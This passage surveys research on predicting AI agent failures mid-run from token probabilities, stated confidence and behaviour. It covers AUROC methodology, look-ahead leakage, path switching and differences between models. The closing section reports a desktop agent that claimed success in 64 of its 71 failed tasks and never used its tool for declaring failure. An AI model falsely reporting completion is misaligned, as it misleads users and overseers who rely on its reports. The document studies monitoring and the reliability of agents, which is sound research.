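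4. **Include baselines that use nothing from the run.** One should score each run by its task's failure rate, and another should use only the text of the task. For the pooled figure, leave the run's own outcome out of the failure rate. For the within-task figure, use the same rate for every attempt. Otherwise a failed run gets a lower risk score than a successful one, because its own failure no longer counts, and the within-task AUROC comes out as 0.
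5. **Calculate AUROC separately for each task with mixed outcomes, then average.** Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs, so a task with five failures and five successes counts for 25 and one with nine successes and one failure counts for 9. Zhou and colleagues weight all questions equally. Report the weighting, the pooled AUROC and $w$ alongside the result.
6. **Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole tasks.** Attempts at the same task are not independent, so resampling single runs would usually make the interval too narrow.
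7. **Train the predictor again without the logprobs.** If the token count and the overlap between steps give the same within-task AUROC, the logprobs have added nothing.

The number of tasks with mixed outcomes limits the precision. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for $\sigma$, the standard deviation of within-task AUROC for a predictor that has no within-task signal. If task $u$ has $n_u$ attempts, which form $m_u$ pairs of a failure and a success, then

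$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_u m_u\,(n_u + 1)}{12\left(\sum_u m_u\right)^2}$$

With 100 mixed-outcome tasks and ten attempts at each, $\sigma$ is 0.019 if half the attempts fail and 0.024 if two in ten do. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.04 to 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish a within-task AUROC of 0.6 from guessing, but not an AUROC of 0.52. If 35% to 41% of tasks have mixed outcomes, as in the coding recordings with ten attempts per task, finding 100 of them requires about 250 to 290 tasks and up to 2,900 runs. Pham and colleagues' agent took 61 seconds per FRAMES question on average, so that many runs would take about two days on their laptop.

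## When in a run the signal becomes informative

Stopping a run early saves the most compute, but an agent that will eventually fail may still have a good chance of success at that point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this chance directly. They took coding runs that had failed, rebuilt the state of the environment at various steps, and restarted the agent from each one many times. The share of restarts that succeed estimates what they call the prefix value:

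$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the task and everything up to step $t$, and the agent continues with its remaining steps. Before the first step, the prefix value is the agent's success rate on the task, so within-task AUROC starts at 0.5 and can rise only as the attempts diverge.

An agent using Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 SWE-Bench Verified tasks eight times each. It always solved 77 of them and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved two to six times out of eight, so these runs began with roughly a 25% to 75% chance of success. In every run, that chance eventually fell below 15% and stayed there. In AgentStop's training data, every step of such a run is labeled as failing, including early steps that a successful run could share.

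### Confidence during long research runs

Li and colleagues' *Last Step Matters*, the study with eight attempts per question, measured how well several signals predict failure as a run progresses. It tested five open-weight models, ranging from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per run to search the web and read pages. They answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set about facts that are hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 text-only questions from HLE. Runs averaged 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on BrowseComp-zh and 14 on HLE.

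At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues compared this verbal confidence with perplexity, entropy, the highest entropy of any token and the lowest logprob. They did this at 11 points in each run, from 0% to 100% of its length, using only the information available up to each point. They left out runs of fewer than 11 steps, calculated AUROC separately for the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged the results.

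Halfway through the runs, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Verbal confidence was the best signal throughout, and its mean AUROC jumped to 0.85 when the agent gave its answer. Token probabilities improved less. In finished runs, including the shorter ones, the mean AUROC was 0.68 for the lowest logprob and 0.67 for the perplexity of the last step.

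A score near 0.60 is little help when flagging runs by a confidence threshold. Halfway through, flagging every run with a stated confidence below 80% caught 62% of the failures. Of the flagged runs, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so flagging runs at random would have been right almost as often. At the end, the same threshold caught only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the flagged runs had failed.

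The wording of the confidence question could partly explain why verbal confidence predicted little until near the end of a run. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely its current step was to find useful information, not how likely it was to answer the question correctly. This may also explain part of the gap between its average confidence half-way through (77%) and the success rate (31%). But when Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model, both asking whether the current line of work would lead to the right answer, verbal confidence still predicted little until near the end. The token measures, which don't depend on how the agent interprets a question, were also weak early on.

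Li and colleagues tried six ways to summarise verbal confidence over time. Halfway through the run, the best was the lowest value so far, which raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. They also trained two logistic models and a boosted-tree model on all five signals, but none beat verbal confidence alone at any point in the run.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. Its earlier confidence then applies to a plan it no longer follows. Their example is a BrowseComp question about a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s, Francis L. Bartels, who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

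| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Similar search | 65% |
| 3 | Switch: search for headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch: search for all three clues together | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from Mfantsipim School | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

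Confidence was lowest at step 4, just before the agent opened the right page. A rule that stopped runs at low confidence could have ended this one there.

Li and colleagues looked for switches in the agent's approach by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of HLE runs. BrowseComp runs had 8.5 switches on average. In a check against human labels, the search found only 76% of the switches but made almost no false detections, so the true numbers are probably higher.

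Confidence became more informative after the last detected switch. In the five steps before it, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in absolute value for every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had reached 0.3 to 0.5. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the change. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose at every difficulty level between just before the last switch and five steps after it: from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

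These comparisons are consistent with path switching causing the weak early signal, but they don't prove it. One can identify the last switch only after the run has ended. An agent that has found good evidence has less reason to switch again, so the steps after the last switch tend to be those where it has the most information. That alone could make confidence more accurate toward the end. Early prediction was also weak on HLE, even though most runs there had no detected switch. However, the HLE runs long enough for the progress analysis may have had more switches than average.

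Results from coding tasks offer some further support. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. Halfway through a run, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, well above the average for research questions. They detected a switch in only 50% of runs, with 2.1 per run on average. They suggest that changing direction is harder in coding because earlier commands have already changed files, whereas an abandoned web search leaves nothing to undo. They did not report token probabilities for these tasks.

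### Comparison with AgentStop

AgentStop reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 in the first few steps, but its question-answering runs usually took only two to four steps, so this does not necessarily contradict the results above. Almost none of those runs would have met Li and colleagues' minimum of 11 steps, and by step 3 of a four-step run, most of the work is already done.

The difference between task types fits AgentStop's coding results better than run length does, given the TerminalBench results. AgentStop reached the same AUROC within the first ten steps of runs that often lasted several times as long, so run length doesn't explain its results. However, the comparison with TerminalBench is indirect, because the AgentStop figures are for trained classifiers and the TerminalBench figures are for verbal confidence.

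A later test on coding runs was less favourable to AgentStop. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retrained it on SWE-Bench Verified runs of up to 100 steps by Qwen3.6-27B. They let it check each run throughout, instead of once within the first ten steps, and compared it with a rule that used only the number of steps taken so far. The table shows the results at three limits on how many successful runs each method could stop by mistake.

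| Limit on successful runs stopped | Failures caught by AgentStop | Failures caught by step count | Tokens saved by AgentStop | Tokens saved by step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 54.5% | 50.9% | 37.2% | 33.7% |

AgentStop was only slightly better at every limit, so much of its success on these runs could come from the tendency of failing runs to last longer. Wang and colleagues also built their own monitor, a small language model that reads the text of the run. It caught 30.5% of failures at the 5% limit, so the runs contained useful evidence that AgentStop missed. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps because its early predictions were too noisy.

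The features used to train the classifiers may explain some of the difference between AgentStop and *Last Step Matters*. Li and colleagues' classifiers combined only five signals and lacked a measure of repetition, which AgentStop has in its overlap feature. Repetition seems especially useful. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this method had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for verbal confidence. At the end, verbal confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81.

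*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) provides more evidence for trained features. Pan, Shen and colleagues trained HTC on unfinished runs, as its designers had suggested, and tested it with four models on two sets of web tasks. Its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.86, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 for the agent's average stated confidence so far. A logistic model combining several simple confidence scores did better than stated confidence but worse than HTC in all eight tests.

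However, these figures measure something different from AgentStop's. To avoid labelling valid early steps as failing, Pan and colleagues had a language model find the first serious error in each failed run that the agent never corrected, and they labelled only the steps from that error onward as failing. Later steps are therefore more likely to have the failing label. HTC's features include the number of steps, so it can predict the label partly from how long the run has lasted.

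Such labels also may not mark the point where a run goes wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four other language models to mark the first mistake in their failed coding runs, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and after the marked steps. The chance did not fall at 64 of the 95 steps tested. For human labels, it did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

### Look-ahead leakage

Measuring progress as a percentage of a run's final length can make early prediction look better than it is. At the 25% point, a 12-step run has completed 3 steps and a 60-step run has completed 15. A predictor that uses the step count therefore has access to the run's final length, which is often related to failure. This use of information from later in the run is called look-ahead leakage.

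*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested Automata at percentage checkpoints and reported an AUROC of 0.66 at the 25% point of coding runs by SWE-agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the predictor and checked that it matched the published result on complete runs (0.806, against 0.799) before comparing different checkpoints.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC |
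|---|---|
| Run up to 25% of its final length | 0.630 |
| Final length alone | 0.614 |
| Run up to a fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Run up to a fixed number of turns, similar to the 25% checkpoint | 0.566 |

Using a fixed number of turns instead of a percentage of the run removed about half of the predictor's advantage over guessing. A run's final length alone predicted failure better than the predictor did at either fixed checkpoint.

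*Last Step Matters* also measures position in a run as a percentage of its final length. Leakage probably affects it less, because one confidence score contains less information about length than a count of steps. If longer runs fail more often, leakage would usually make the early AUROCs too high, so it wouldn't explain why they are low. The percentages are still little help in deciding when to stop a run, because an agent at step 20 could be halfway through or almost finished. The final AUROC of 0.85 doesn't have this problem, because the software can tell when the agent has given its answer.

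### Runs that end early

Checking every run after the same number of steps avoids look-ahead leakage, but runs that have already ended drop out, so later checkpoints cover a different group of runs. AUROC can then change even if the signal in each run stays the same. In an extreme case, AgentStop's coding runs have no successes after step 60, so AUROC is undefined beyond that point.

The same problem could explain some of AgentStop's improvement on FRAMES at steps 4 and 5. Successful runs usually took two to four steps, so many of them had ended by step 5. The classifier may have had more evidence by then, or the remaining runs may have been easier to tell apart.

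Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results for their behaviour-based predictor on SWE-agent show both a rising AUROC and a shrinking set of runs.

| Turns completed | Runs remaining | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

To separate the two effects, they repeated the analysis using only the 63,657 runs that reached at least ten turns. In this fixed group, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Runs dropping out therefore can't explain this increase, and the predictor got better at separating failed from successful attempts at the same task. The further rise to 0.653 at 20 turns is less certain, because more than 40% of the runs in the group had ended by then.

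The signal doesn't always get stronger as a run goes on. On SWE-rebench, where the agent used a stronger model, the same kind of predictor still did no better than chance within tasks after 20 turns. In the Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recordings, behaviour was also almost useless as a predictor in the first ten turns. Its within-task AUROC reached 0.656 only on complete runs, when stopping could no longer save anything.

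## Why the signal differs between models

A predictor can work for one model and fail for another. AgentStop found a signal in the log-probabilities of 30-billion-parameter models but not in those of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Pham and colleagues gave the small model the same search tools and trained classifiers on its own runs, but the lowest log-probabilities of its failed and successful runs overlapped.

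| Model | Tasks | Runs | Success rate | Tokens written per run | AUROC in early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FRAMES | 668 | 62% | 600 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | FRAMES | 746 | 21% | 500 | about 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SimpleQA | 3,525 | 86% | 200 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SimpleQA | 4,231 | 73% | 200 | about 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | SWE-Bench Verified | 500 | 19% | 7,400 | 0.6–0.7 |

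Pham and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a clearer confidence signal, possibly because it is more capable. They did not test this hypothesis.

### What else differed between the two models

Success rate can't fully explain the difference. The coding agent solved only 19% of its tasks and still had a signal, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 73% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had none. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because the small model failed on about 1,100 SimpleQA questions, enough for a margin of error of about 0.02 on first-step AUROC. The models also wrote similar amounts of text on each benchmark, with 500 to 600 tokens per run on FRAMES and about 200 on SimpleQA.

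Other differences are harder to rule out. The larger model is a "mixture of experts", which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while the smaller one uses all 1.7 billion. The two therefore do fairly similar amounts of computation per token, but the larger one can store many more facts. It is also an updated version, dated July 2025 in its name, so its training may have differed. The questions differed slightly too, because Pham and colleagues removed those that each model could answer from memory, and the larger model could answer two to nine times as many this way.

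Results from a model of intermediate size would have helped explain the difference. Pham and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on FRAMES, where it succeeded 40% of the time, but only to see whether a smaller model would save energy. They don't report whether AgentStop could predict its failures.

For the small model, neither the logprobs nor AgentStop's other features, the token count and the overlap between steps, predicted failure. The AUROC was pooled across questions, so AgentStop apparently couldn't even detect which questions were hard for the model.

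Classifiers trained on one of the two models also failed on the other. This was almost inevitable, because even training directly on the small model's runs had found no pattern. That left nothing to transfer to the large model, and little chance that a classifier trained on the large model would work on the small model's runs. Pham and colleagues instead attribute the failure to differences in the models' logprobs and behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether a classifier could transfer between two models that both have a signal.

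### Token probabilities in models of other sizes

If size explained the contrast, larger models should have a stronger signal in other studies too. Mammen and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another family. The table gives the AUROC of the mean token probability for each type of task, with the success rate in brackets. The last two columns compare the average AUROC of the mean token probability with that of HTC.

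| Model | Command line | Databases | Python | Average | Average for HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.627 (34%) | 0.624 (71%) | 0.555 (51%) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.510 (30%) | 0.702 (67%) | 0.509 (47%) | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.482 (23%) | 0.454 (50%) | 0.520 (36%) | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The 14-billion-parameter model has the highest average, but the two Qwen models give no clear evidence that size matters. The larger one leads on command-line and Python tasks by about the margin of error, while the smaller one leads on database tasks by more than that. The DeepSeek model is almost as large as the smaller Qwen model, yet its mean token probability was useless for predicting failure on all three types of task.

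HTC nearly removes the difference between the models. On the DeepSeek model's runs, it had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73, so the record contained information about failure that the mean did not capture. Some of that information may be run length. Different features may therefore reveal a signal in a model that seems to have none, although Pham and colleagues' small model had none even with AgentStop's larger feature set.

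Li and colleagues tested much larger models on long research tasks. The next table shows how well the lowest logprob in a finished run and the perplexity of its last step each predicted failure, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Success rate | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | HLE | Last-step perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion (all) | 41% | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.681 | 0.70 |
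| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion (10 billion) | 39% | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.682 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion (32 billion) | 38% | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 50% | 0.757 | 0.631 | 0.565 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 62% | 0.665 | 0.622 | 0.705 | 0.55 |

The lowest logprob does not predict failure steadily better as models get larger. Its average AUROC rises from 0.68 for the smallest model to 0.72 for GLM-4.7, then falls to 0.65 and 0.66 for the two largest. Perplexity's AUROC decreases as success rate increases across all five models. Five models are too few to establish a trend, especially when three of them have success rates within three percentage points of each other, but these results do not support the idea that token probabilities become more informative as models improve.

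For some features, the direction of the relationship depends on the model. One example is the lowest logprob in each step, averaged over the run. With GLM-4.7, a low average predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68 on all three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the AUROC was 0.35 to 0.38, so successful runs tended to have lower averages. A rule that stopped GLM-4.7's runs when the average was low would mostly stop the wrong runs on DeepSeek-V3.2. This reversal is better evidence against transfer than AgentStop's test, because both models have a signal.

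### Behaviour gives weaker models away

Signals based on an agent's behaviour, such as its errors and repetitions, are more informative for weaker models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models on LiveClawBench and found that within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.662 (*p* = 0.0038). AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. They found the same pattern within a model family. On the SWE-agent coding tasks, AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

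The figures for single models are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.15 by the formula in the section on task difficulty, because LiveClawBench has about three attempts per task and an average of 29 tasks with mixed outcomes per model. The correlation is more reliable because it uses all 17 models, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat it only as an association, since the models differ in more than capability.

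A strong agent may make fewer obvious mistakes, such as repeating a failed command, so its failed runs look more like its successful ones. If so, the small Qwen model's failures in AgentStop should have been easier to predict from token counts and overlap. They weren't, perhaps because the question-answering runs were short. An agent that writes 200 tokens in two or three steps has little opportunity to repeat itself.

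### Capability and the quality of the probabilities

The best evidence for Pham and colleagues' hypothesis comes from multiple-choice questions. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions, using almost 600,000 prompts in total. The models answered with a single letter, without any reasoning, and the probability of that letter was the confidence score. The table shows most of the results, with each family's models ordered by size where known.

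| Models | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, 40B | 29%, 44% | 0.518, 0.596 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 41%, 47%, 58% | 0.573, 0.601, 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 59%, 78% | 0.712, 0.817 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 57%, 69% | 0.635, 0.616 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | 52%, 69% | 0.668, 0.675 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo | 67%, 87% | 0.757, 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Accuracy seems to matter more than size. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B had almost the same accuracy and similar AUROCs, although Llama 2 70B is nearly nine times as large. Mixtral, a mixture of experts like Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a lower AUROC than the smaller Mistral 7B, so this comparison gives no evidence that Qwen3-30B-A3B's signal is clearer because of its architecture.

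Guessing probably explains the low end of the table. Falcon 7B answered only 29% of the questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four options. When a model guesses, its correct answers are mostly luck, so its probabilities don't separate them from the wrong ones. This explanation doesn't fit the small Qwen model well, because SimpleQA questions have no options to guess from and the model answered most of them correctly.

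Agent runs also differ greatly from single-letter answers. The probability of an answer letter measures only the model's confidence in its answer, while the lowest logprobs in an agent run also come from choices of wording and search terms. Greater capability could make answer-letter probabilities more informative without doing the same for the logprobs in agent runs. Alternatively, a model may need some minimum capability before its probabilities become useful, with other differences mattering more beyond that point. That would fit both Plaut and colleagues' results and the lack of a trend in Li and colleagues' much stronger models.

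Small models can also give a useful signal. In Zhou and colleagues' reasoning experiments, Gemma 4 E4B had a clearer within-question signal than the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

### Post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, such as reinforcement learning or training on people's preferences. Post-training can sharpen the model's distributions, moving probability toward the most likely tokens.

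*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that base models were well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues compare this with their own results. The chat models they tested were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, with *p* = 0.47). Yet the probabilities of most chat models could still be used to rank right answers above wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

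Sharpening can change a model's probabilities without changing their ranking. Suppose post-training doubles every score the network produces, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. In a choice between two tokens, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.99. Both are now too high, but their order is the same, so a predictor that uses this one probability has the same AUROC as before.

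Sharpening is more likely to weaken the signal in an agent's lowest logprobs, because it also changes which tokens the agent writes. In the same example, a token's probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.003, so the agent would write it about once in 360 choices instead of once in 20. Most steps would then contain no very unlikely token, and a predictor based on the lowest logprobs would have less information to use. No study cited here tests this by comparing agents before and after post-training.

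Each developer's methods may also sharpen the probabilities differently. Zhang and colleagues compared six models' raw confidence on SimpleQA before applying HTC. GPT-4o's had the highest AUROC but was less well calibrated than GPT-4.1's, and GPT-OSS-20B's was especially badly calibrated. HTC improved the results for all six. Differences in post-training might also explain why perplexity was so uninformative for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 in Li and colleagues' tests, but nobody has shown this.

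### Distillation from a larger model

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. The student could learn the teacher's confidence without its knowledge. If the teacher gives the correct year of an event a probability of 0.95, training pushes the student toward 0.95. A student too small to store the fact may learn only to give dates in such sentences a high probability, and then write wrong dates with confidence.

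The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this kind of training in two phases. The student first learns from text the teachers wrote. It then writes its own responses, and training adjusts its scores to bring its token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The second phase therefore directly changes the token probabilities that AgentStop uses.

However, the developers distilled both Qwen3-1.7B and the original Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way, so distillation alone can't explain why only one of them had a signal. The gap between teacher and student might explain it, since the smaller teacher has about 19 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B but only slightly more than Qwen3-30B-A3B. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work suggesting that a teacher far ahead of its student can push the student toward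 reasoning and word choices it can't support. That work is about how well distillation transfers ability, and doesn't show that a large gap makes the student's probabilities worse at predicting failure.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that distillation causes overconfidence. They study distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but is given extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher's distributions sharper, and the student learns to match them without having it.

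Their measurements are less conclusive than the argument. One distillation method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions from 90% to 97%, but it also raised accuracy from 31% to 49%. The model was still badly overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 to 48 percentage points. These figures also measure stated confidence, which can change differently from token probabilities.

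### Failures without low probabilities

A weak model might also fail without producing unusually low logprobs. If it reads an article about the wrong person and gives little probability to any alternative, it can continue to a wrong answer with the probability of every token close to 1. A stronger model might give some probability to another search, which would lower the logprob of the token it writes, even if it then makes the same mistake.

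The evidence for this conjecture is indirect. Grotov and Malykh found that actions in failed coding runs had low entropy, which suggests that confident mistakes occur, but they did not compare weak and strong models.

The overlap in Pham and colleagues' data could also arise because the small model is uncertain in almost every run, even when it finds the right answer. Its successful runs would then have logprobs as low as its failed ones. If the model instead fails without uncertainty, the logprobs of its failed runs would be as high as those of its successful runs. Comparing the small model's logprobs with the larger model's on questions that both attempted, using the recordings published with AgentStop, could help distinguish these explanations.

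### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing comparisons change several things at once. A better experiment would compare several sizes from one model family with the same training. The original Qwen3 release is suitable because its developers trained five dense models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, through the same distillation process. The main comparison should exclude the 32-billion-parameter model, since it served as a teacher.

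Each model would attempt every task about ten times, so that AUROC can be calculated within each task. Success rates also need to match across models. Otherwise a small model that fails nearly everything would have a different mix of tasks from a large one that fails only the hardest. One way to match them is to use, for each model, the tasks it solves in three to seven of ten attempts, and then repeat the analysis on tasks in this range for more than one model.

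Further comparisons could test the other explanations.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Five Qwen3 models with matched success rates | AUROC still rises with size |
| Capability | The same models, with and without matching | AUROC rises with size only before matching |
| Post-training | The base and chat versions of one model score the same runs | The base version's logprobs separate failures better |
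| Distillation | One small model before and after distillation | AUROC falls even though the success rate rises |
| Failures without low probabilities | The step where a run goes wrong and similar steps in successful runs | Logprobs drop at the mistake in large models but not in small ones |

The effect of post-training is easier to test by having the base model score existing runs than by using it as an agent, because base models often don't follow an agent's required format. *OC-OPD* (2026) provides a convenient set-up for testing distillation. Its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, and one of its students, Qwen3-1.7B, are the two models Pham and colleagues compared. For the last test, restarting failed runs from different steps, as Shen and colleagues did, can show where the chance of success falls.

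With 100 mixed-outcome tasks per model, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 0.05 to 0.07. That is small enough to detect a difference as large as AgentStop's, if it also appears within tasks. The small model averages 37 seconds per FRAMES question on Pham and colleagues' laptop, so 2,900 runs would take about 30 hours.

### Retrain and retest for every model

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers can't use a model's size or benchmark scores to judge whether its logprobs will predict failure. Pham and colleagues recommend a separate classifier for each model. One classifier could also serve several models if it were trained on runs from all of them, each labeled with its model, but each new release would probably still require retraining.

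A small test with 100 failed and 100 successful runs can come first. Its margin of error for AUROC is about 0.08, which is enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.65 from guessing, but not one of 0.55. On FRAMES, 500 runs would take about five hours with the small Qwen model and eight to nine hours with the large one.

The test should measure the direction of each feature as well as its strength, because a low value can predict failure in one model and success in another. If a model shows no signal, features of the whole record are still worth trying, since HTC found a signal in DeepSeek-Coder's runs where the mean token probability had none. If AUROC stays near 0.5 on several hundred runs, a stopping rule based on these features would be about as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

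## What token confidence leaves out

Even when a model's logprobs predict failure fairly well, some failures can't be detected from them. A logprob is the log of the probability the model assigns to a token given the text so far. The probability that the task will succeed also depends on whether that text is true, what the task requires and how the environment responds.

### Two different probabilities

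Let $h$ be the task and everything in the run so far, and let $a$ be an action the agent might take next. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid h) = \sum_a p(a \mid h)\,P(\text{success} \mid h, a)$$

The model's token probabilities give only $p(a \mid h)$, the chance that the agent takes each action, and not $P(\text{success} \mid h, a)$, the chance that the task succeeds after that action.

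Suppose one agent is choosing between two good search phrases, each with a probability of 0.5 and a 90% chance of leading to success. The agent's chance of success is 90%, although the phrase it writes has a logprob of −0.7. Another agent finds a figure on an outdated page. It has a 0.99 probability of copying the figure, which ruins the task, and a 0.01 probability of checking a newer page, which would lead to success 90% of the time. This agent's chance of success is 0.9%, but the copied figure has a logprob of −0.01.

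| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model nearly certain of every token** | The agent copies the right figure from a current page | The agent copies a wrong figure from an outdated page |
| **Model unsure of some tokens** | The agent hesitates between two good search phrases | The agent guesses a file name, and no such file exists |

A predictor that treats low logprobs as a warning would rate the agent with the outdated figure as safer than the one with two good search phrases. Such a predictor can work only if models usually assign higher probabilities to actions that lead to success, and only experiments can show how often they do.

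Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, make the same distinction. Their system has four agents that prepare insurance data, build a risk model, review the work and explain it. It averages the logprobs of each agent's output, uses validation runs to convert the average into a probability of success, and combines the results into an estimate for the whole workflow. The conversion can correct for a model's average overconfidence. But it gives the same estimate to any two outputs with the same average, so it can't distinguish a correct figure from a wrong one that the model copied with equal confidence.

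They ran the workflow with three small models, on the original data and on data with deliberate errors.

| Model | Estimated chance of success, original data | Estimated chance of success, data with errors | Errors detected by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 90% |

The errors hardly changed the estimates, and the model with the highest estimate detected the fewest errors. The test was small, with 10 runs on the original data and 20 altered datasets per model. In a separate test, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the estimated chance of success from 59% to 87%. Custers and Aslansefat don't report whether the workflow actually succeeded more often at the lower temperature.

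### Failures that need no unlikely token

An agent can fail by leaving something out, and an action it never takes has no logprob. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule. The agent retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, but guessed without looking at the list. The guess may have had a low logprob, but ignoring the list produced no token.

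Agents can also misread the goal. Once an agent's plan contains wrong assumptions, every later token that follows them can be easy to predict. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. One agent had to edit a document and planned its changes around wrong assumptions about the required style. It carried out the plan correctly, but the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent a plan with the right content, it scored 0.99.

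Other failures start outside the model. In the same study, one run failed because the benchmark's own scoring program crashed. Another ended when the model provider's content filter reacted to text on the screen, including a visible password. Token probabilities can't predict faults like these unless the agent sees signs of them while it is still writing.

Neither study reports token probabilities for these particular runs, so the examples show only that such failures don't require an unlikely token.

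### False claims of completion

An agent can also claim success when it has failed. Kumar and colleagues' main agent used Qwen3.7-plus and fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Its claims of success were right 88% of the time when it made them within ten steps, but only 41% after more than fifty.

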